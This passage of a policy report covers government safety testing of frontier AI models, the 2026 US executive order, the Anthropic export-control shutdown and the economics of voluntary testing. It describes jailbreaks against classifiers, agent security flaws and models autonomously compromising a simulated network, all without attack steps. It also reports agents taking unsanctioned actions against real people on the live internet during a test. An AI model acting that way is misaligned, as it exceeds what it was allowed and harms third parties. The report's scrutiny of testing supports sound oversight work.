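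UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's software, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining classifiers. It also closed gaps that let harmful material in or out without moderation. OpenAI does not say how long these repairs took. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the whole system had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned their account before they finished.

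CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version. In certain circumstances, the flaws would have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first believed that attackers could not use the flaws, but further work showed that they could. OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them.

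Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks, the Constitutional Classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched one group of flaws that had let requests past its early classifiers, and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, the company decided to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. It was still using another, more recent one to improve the safeguards when it published its account. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took.

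These are the best examples of voluntary testing making a product safer, and the institutes confirm them in general terms. NIST wrote that the companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work. UK AISI said such testing has two purposes, to help developers strengthen their systems and to inform governments. But most of the detail comes from two companies that want to be seen as cooperative, and neither published the share of attacks that got past its misuse safeguards before and after the repairs.

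The repairs did not stop all jailbreaks. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The testing probably made attacks slower and easier to notice, which helps much more when the company monitors user accounts.

The ChatGPT Agent flaws also differ from the misuse that written guidance mostly covers. They would have let an outsider attack OpenAI's customers, so the company had an obvious commercial reason to fix them quickly. A safeguard that occasionally lets through a dangerous biology answer harms no customer directly, and tightening it may annoy legitimate researchers. The one-day repair of the Agent flaws is therefore weak evidence of how fast a company would fix a biology safeguard.

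### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Windows environments, for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software monitors the machines for signs of attack. The designers did not plant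 a route through the network for models to find.

Each run began on a machine connected to the network but without login details for it. The models received only the objective of taking administrative control of the research systems.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

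Mathur reports these run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The samples are small, so even twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. That rate would still be far above the 3 in 10 that the best model managed on a much easier network in April.

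UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its staff were also struck that the models solved it by forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier ranges.

The test has several limits, most of which made the models' job easier. A setup mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the internet-facing machines, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could have got in from the internet. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders to notice an intruder. The testers had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was small and ran entirely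 on the company's own machines, while most real organisations rely on cloud services.

Other limits of the tests may make the scores understate what a model could do. UK AISI regards the scores as a minimum because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. Real company networks also have careless users and forgotten old systems, which Zero Energy lacked.

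The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking disabled. Measuring what a criminal could do with the public version would require a second test in which people use the model with the safeguards on.

### What a tester can do with such a result

When UK AISI's testers find a hole in a safeguard, they can tell OpenAI, which can close it. OpenAI can't fix a model's skill at breaking into networks in the same way, because that skill also makes the model good at finding and fixing flaws. The company can only strengthen the safeguards around the model, restrict who uses it, or hold back its release.

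OpenAI's policy for this decision is its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, and said while it was still preparing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out Critical for that model. The Zero Energy runs come close to meeting the second condition, though on a simulated target with nobody defending it. An outside test of this kind makes it harder for a company to dismiss evidence that a model has crossed its threshold, but OpenAI still sets the threshold and decides what to do when a model crosses it.

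The institute can also warn the people who run networks, which is probably how the December result did the most good. The National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment alongside the report. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and perhaps likely, compromise some British company networks without human help. He added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. The centre advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier and to install security fixes within hours.

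Haigh also predicted that anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities during 2027, based on UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. If so, testing a closed model gives defenders a few months' notice before such abilities are widely available, which helps them whether or not OpenAI changes anything.

UK AISI cannot delay a release or set conditions on it. Public versions of both models were already available when it published the Zero Energy result. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and may have told OpenAI what it found, but network owners had to wait for the December report. They also could not compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, because the institute had not yet tested other companies' latest models on the range.

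### Too little time

Critics usually complain that testing before release is rushed. OpenAI thinks continuing work is more useful than one-off tests before a launch, and Anthropic found that testers needed sustained contact to uncover the more complex flaws. CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent supports both companies, since it had early access but found the two serious flaws in the released product.

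The main obstacle is the time needed to prepare a test, not computing time. At the median prices, all twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs would cost about $2,000, and a tester can run them side by side in a couple of days. But if a new model turns out to be too good for the existing ranges, nobody can build another range that takes five months to build before release, even with the maximum of 30 days under the 2026 executive order. The institutes therefore have to guess in advance how hard the next test should be, and UK AISI's 2026 guess proved wrong within the year.

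Handling models without safeguards is also risky for the testers. In an evaluation on 28 July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. Nobody was misusing the models, but the incident shows that a developer takes a risk when it lends a model with the safeguards off. UK AISI has since changed the security of its testing systems, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet disconnected.

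### CAISI's money, leadership and independence

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would easily pay for tokens, but it is small for the security researchers, biologists and secure facilities a government needs to test five companies' models, build new ranges and write standards at the same time. UK AISI has a much larger budget and still needed outside help with Zero Energy.

CAISI's directors have also left soon after being appointed. Chris Fall, who had just taken over when the center announced the May 2026 agreements, lasted about three months. Turnover would do less damage at a regulator, whose legal powers don't depend on who is in charge. CAISI can rely only on its relationships with the companies, and they may be reluctant to hand over their most sensitive models when they don't know who will be running the center by the end of the test.

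CAISI, the American institute, has stopped publishing research, which removes the main way for outsiders to judge its work. In 2024 it published evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Its public evaluations in 2026 have included several Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission. One of these was Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with UK AISI. The most detailed public evidence about what the leading American models can do on a hardened network now comes from a British institute.

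There may be good reasons to keep some findings private. A full report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers, and companies might share less if they expected the findings to appear in the news. But CAISI could still publish a score, a date and a sentence on whether the company had fixed the problem, since these would reveal little sensitive detail. It publishes none of them, so outsiders can't tell whether an evaluation was thorough.

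Independence is harder to judge. CAISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines for any access, and it answers to an administration that wants American AI to win abroad. The planned transfer of senior officials to the White House would bring the testing closer to the people with that aim. None of this proves that anyone has softened a finding, but it would be very hard to find out while the reports are unpublished.

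### The American request about British testing

In September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity policy office. A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before its partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request.

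UK AISI did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of American organisations, so the request may not have been the reason. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models, and cited GPT-6 Astra.

No law required either company to comply. But the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic would have been unwise to treat a White House request as optional. UK AISI turned out to need the consent of both the developer and the developer's government to test a model.

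The White House reversed the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* dates the news to 11 October. The reversal restored UK AISI's access, but either a company or Washington could end it again. Narayan then announced plans to strengthen Britain's defences against AI threats, and urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British AI policy research body, criticised the plans for containing no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

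## Early government access under the 2026 US executive order

Testing agreements let each company decide which models to hand over and when. The White House began to want a more regular process after April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models before outside customers get them.

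### What Section 3 asks for

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

A model that scores above a threshold on the benchmark is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how close its model came to the threshold. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from working out for themselves whether their models are covered, but there is a reasonable case for it. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published benchmark, and attackers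 could learn from it what the NSA considers difficult.

A developer has to ask whether its model is covered, and the framework is supposed to let it ask while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

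The 30 days run only until the release to trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the total delay could be much longer than a month.

The delay is mainly useful for giving defenders a head start, which NIST's guidance also suggests for hacking risks. For the same purpose, the order directs CISA to help state governments, rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to run a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The clearinghouse opened in July as GOLD EAGLE.

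Section 3 does not require models to pass a test or companies to fix the problems testers find. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if they and the company disagree about how serious a problem is. The center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, also doubted that the agencies could do the work. CISA had lost a third of its staff, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little expertise in AI.

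The order also leaves out weapons design. It would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. But the leading models tend to be good at both, and CAISI tests for chemical and biological risks under its own agreements. Early access also helps less against biological weapons. Companies can patch software in days or weeks, but a hospital with early access to a model can't do much in a month to protect its patients from a new disease.

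Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The disclaimer covers only Section 3, so it doesn't stop an agency from restricting a model under another law. Under its closing provisions, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer.

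According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump rejected the draft over fears that it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, helped persuade him to reject it, and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

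### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Mythos 5 was the company's most capable model, and Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with stronger safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

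On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without an export licence, and threatening civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

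*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what led to the letter. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic said that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. It said that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find, and that the government had described its evidence only verbally.

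Neither side appears to have published the demonstration, so outsiders can't settle the matter. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* lends some support to Anthropic's version. It quotes a security researcher who had seen the findings and thought the questions were ones ordinary defenders would ask. If other models could do the same work, removing Fable did little to protect anyone. But a small demonstration can be an early sign of a larger weakness, and the government may have known things it did not tell the company.

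Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A ban on foreign users is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The ban stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American.

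Some critics suspected that the June letter was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies denied that the dispute had any connection with the June letter, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter.

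Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In the talks that followed, Brown and government specialists went line by line through how the models behaved under stress, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos again. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable.

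Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Fable returned with stricter safeguards that more often passed requests to weaker models. Anthropic had made commitments to the government that neither side has published. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke those commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*. By September he had said of the company, "They've done what we asked," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

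### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and chief executive Sam Altman had discussed the model at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that advises the president on science, then asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

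OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company accepted the limit as a temporary step because the framework did not exist yet, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

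Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below Critical because the model found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce one that worked. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of computing to attack its own system and find weaknesses, and it planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. The government's delay therefore overlapped with testing that OpenAI had reason to do anyway.

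CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, ending the 13-day limited preview.

The agencies had until the start of August to finish the framework, so neither company's case followed it, and officials were improvising. Section 3 of the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge, but two White House offices made the request to OpenAI and CAISI did the testing. The two cases are therefore better evidence of what the administration was willing to do than of how the finished framework works.

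### The unpublished framework

The White House said it finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that officials have described it only in general terms, without disclosing its contents, its legal basis or the companies taking part. Allen's organisation, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had approached OpenAI.

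The White House argued that national security tests may involve classified information. A spokesperson added that even if documents are unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

In September Protect Democracy agreed with the government to narrow its request to the framework itself, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Its letter covered 30 records totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reviews the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

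The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for national security secrets, writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage". TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reported in September that the benchmark is classified but the framework is not, which is hard to reconcile with the government's position. Parts of the document may be sensitive, but the government said it could not separate out even a paragraph for release.

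The government pointed to a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May for the legal authority, but withheld that too. The draft includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. An unsigned draft can't give anyone legal power, although it can show what those lawyers thought. The signed order doesn't cite a specific statute.

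In the other 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The records date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, to 17 September, so the government began clearing partners before the framework existed and continued after it was complete. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose partners from among their customers and officials approve them.

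A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would help anyone hoping to steal it, which is a good reason not to publish these names. That reason doesn't apply to the general terms of a voluntary programme. Developers outside the largest companies would want to know how to take part, and Congress would want to know what the agencies have promised. No court appears to have ruled on the refusal yet.

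Cairncross, who built the arrangement, has since left. In November the White House replaced him with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Public rules would tell companies what to expect after such a change, but what they can expect here may depend on how Davies interprets seven pages that few outsiders have seen.

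### Does export law reach a model offered as a service?

The June letter to Anthropic was a legal order, so it matters whether the law supported it. Congress and the Commerce Department designed export controls for things that change hands, such as machines, blueprints and source code. Someone who uses Fable sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has exported anything.

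Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. These letters take effect immediately, without public notice. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

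The government's main difficulty is Commerce's past advice. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and it has never withdrawn those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if Commerce already had that power. Another difficulty is that the regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national. One customer that sued over the letter, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada.

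The government has arguments on its side. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, because the rules cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. If Fable writes working attack code for someone in Moscow, Anthropic has arguably exported it. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. To justify a ban on all use, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

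The government could also argue that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because extraction attacks can copy a model's abilities through repeated questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code. Commerce has also said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

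Export law fits the weights much better, because anyone who has them has the model. But a control on the weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them directly, not ordinary customers. The letter's legal basis was therefore probably weak for nearly everyone it affected.

That did not help Anthropic, which faced criminal penalties and complied the same evening. Legion LegalTech filed its lawsuit on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. No ruling seems to have followed, so the government could make the same argument again. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which Commerce would identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control that applies to any company whose model has them.

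Export law is also a limited way to control releases because it restricts only foreigners' access. A company that could verify its users' citizenship could comply and keep selling to Americans. The letter removed Fable from the American market only because Anthropic had no citizenship check.

### Is this de facto licensing?

Critics on both the left and the right think that the United States now has de facto licensing, meaning that companies need the government's consent to release a model although no law requires it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew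 the requirements for approval.

Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, goes further, calling the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and arguing that it may be worse than an open one. Londoño dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but thinks the agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, with due process and oversight by Congress, while an AI company has none of these protections and has to negotiate in private.

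The critics disagree about what should replace it. Londoño wants a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overrule the decision. It accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that nobody can check how officials use the power. As a hypothetical example, it describes officials giving the Republican Party early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the secrecy of the partner lists would make it hard to detect.

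GPT-5.6 fits the description closely. OpenAI wanted to release the model openly, but officials asked it to wait, approved its early customers and then cleared the full launch. No law required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models for refusing a request, at least on Sacks's account. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said so, and said it cooperated because this was the best route to a wide release.

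The Anthropic case is different because Commerce forced a recall by law, imposing a licence requirement on a product already on sale. It supports the argument mainly by showing what can happen to a company that refuses. Londoño concludes that companies that don't submit to voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had submitted Fable to government testers before the launch, and this did not protect it. A real licence would have given the company some protection, since a regulator would normally have to follow a set procedure before revoking it.

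The administration has said little in reply to these criticisms. In the order, Trump promised not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and to work with companies so that secure technology reaches users quickly. This supports a reasonable case for flexibility. The NSA can move a classified threshold as models improve, without waiting for Congress or a long rule-making process. Officials can also tailor their requests to one model and drop them once satisfied. Just Security lends this case some support in its analysis of the June letter, noting that Commerce may have no option but one-off orders unless the government accepts broader safety rules.

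The review of GPT-5.6 supports the administration on speed. The government tested and cleared the model in 13 days, while about 20 companies used it. Even this short delay has a cost for developers. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that developers make much of their money on a model in its first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period is four months, 13 days is about a tenth of it. Ball has an interest in the matter because he announced in June that he was joining OpenAI, as Page reported in The Free Press.

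Acting quickly looks less attractive in the Anthropic case. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from many agencies then spent more than two weeks in meetings with the company. They did the careful technical work after the shutdown, when defenders as well as attackers had lost access to the models. A few days of review beforehand might have avoided the episode if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, but could have been dangerous if Sacks was right. That danger is the best argument for letting the government act before a review.

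An emergency power with a deadline would address much of that concern. The government could suspend a model immediately but would have to give written reasons within, say, a week, and defend them before a judge. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law with a fair and transparent process. The order's benchmark may already provide part of what such a law would need. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark is the foundation of a workable mandatory system because it can measure when a model has become dangerous.

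The informal arrangement is also hard to challenge in court. In an analysis of the order, Just Security argued that judges would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme that had no statute behind it. When a company accepts a request, there is very little for a judge to block. OpenAI had no order to appeal, and the customers who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would also have struggled to identify an order they could challenge.

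"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes June and July 2026, at least for the two companies involved. It is less certain that it describes the period since August. The withheld emails show that officials were still clearing early users in mid-September, but this is part of the voluntary scheme and doesn't prove that a company needs permission for a full launch. The best test would be a company releasing a covered model over the government's objection or without asking. Because the threshold is classified and the government won't say who takes part, the public can't tell whether any company has tried this.

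## Why companies take part or hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic have let government scientists test their models since 2024, although no law required it and the tests take up their engineers' time. Economists studied similar behaviour in the 1990s, when manufacturers cut pollution that no rule limited. Their economic models are simple but explain much of what AI companies do.

### The threat of a rule

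Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, considered a polluter that negotiates with a regulator, knowing that a legislature may pass a law if the talks fail. They found that with only one polluter, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off. The polluter will generally agree to do more when the law is more likely.

For an AI company deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme, the basic condition is:

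C − B < p × R

C is the cost of the voluntary action, and B is the company's private benefit from it, such as free testing. On the other side of the comparison, p is the probability that a binding rule will follow if the company refuses, and R is what that rule would cost the company.

Suppose that testing and early access would cost a company $40 million in staff time and delayed sales and bring it $15 million in benefits, so joining has a net cost of $25 million. (All figures here are invented.) A binding rule would cost the company $200 million. If it thinks refusing carries a 20% chance of a rule, the expected cost of refusing is $40 million, so it joins. If it thinks the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $20 million, so it stays out. The break-even chance is 12.5%.

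The strength of the threat also limits how much a government can ask for. If the threat has a 20% chance of being carried out, the company would accept a programme costing up to $55 million, which is the $15 million in benefits plus the $40 million expected cost of refusing. At 10%, its limit is $35 million, so it would refuse the $40 million programme but accept a slightly cheaper one that still gives the government most of what it wanted.

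This assumes that joining removes the threat. If a rule may come anyway, a company benefits only to the extent that joining makes the rule less likely. A company that could lower the chance from 20% to 15% by joining would gain just $10 million, so it would stay out.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models the threat of regulation as coming from the public. Companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and the public then decides whether to organise and lobby for a rule. Campaigning is costly, so people will settle for less than a rule would give them. If a rule would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign would cost 30, a voluntary scheme worth 70 is enough to prevent the campaign. Companies don't have to offer anything when campaigning is very hard, and they may also offer nothing when it is very easy, because satisfying the public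 would then cost them more than fighting the rule.

Maxwell and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, a voluntary scheme that prevents a campaign leaves both the companies and the public better off. But they assumed that companies can't reverse their voluntary pollution cuts, as when a factory installs cleaner machinery. An AI company that gives testers one model can withhold the next after public attention has moved on.

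Companies can also influence the threat of regulation. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the probability of a rule as the outcome of a lobbying contest, so a company can spend money on making a rule less likely instead of on safeguards. Governments also sometimes turn to voluntary schemes because they cannot credibly threaten regulation. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that such schemes may be weak tools used where political opposition has ruled out stronger ones.

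The American record only partly fits the theory. For most of 2025, a federal rule on frontier models looked unlikely because President Trump had revoked President Biden's order and opposed regulation. But OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the government institutes, which suggests that for these two companies the private benefits offset much of the burden of testing.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI in May 2026, as the threat of regulation was growing. That same week, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review of models before release (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). The report probably didn't cause the agreements, because companies rarely negotiate them in a few days. But officials had been worried about Anthropic's Mythos model since April, and the companies may well have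 known what officials were considering.

### Letting others pay

A binding rule would usually cover the whole industry, so every company benefits if voluntary action makes the rule unnecessary. Each company would therefore prefer to do nothing while its competitors do enough to satisfy the government.

*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. Cutting emissions lowers a company's profit by the square of the number of units it cuts. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and will otherwise tax both companies $4 for each unit they emit. If both join the voluntary scheme, each cuts 2 units. If only one joins, it has to cut all 4.

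| Profits (company A, company B) | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| A stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

A earns more by staying out if B joins. If B stays out, A earns $84 by making the whole cut itself, compared with $64 under the tax. The stable outcome is therefore that one company makes the whole cut and the other free-rides. If the regulator instead wants emissions down to 12 units, a company that joins alone earns $36, the same as under the tax. Neither company joining is then also a stable outcome, so a more demanding request can cause a voluntary scheme to collapse.

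Free-riding may do more harm in AI than in pollution control. A factory can offset another's pollution by cutting more of its own, but better safeguards at Anthropic don't stop an attacker who uses a competitor's model. If that attack leads to a mandatory rule, Anthropic bears the cost of the rule on top of what it spent on safeguards. However, only a handful of companies build frontier models, so officials would notice if one refused to take part. Maxwell and colleagues found that a company will do its share if its refusal alone would lead to a rule, though companies acting separately do less than they would together.

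A government can also avoid the free-rider problem by threatening companies individually. The export order that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June 2026 applied to no other developer. A company facing such a threat can't leave the work to its competitors.

### What companies gain

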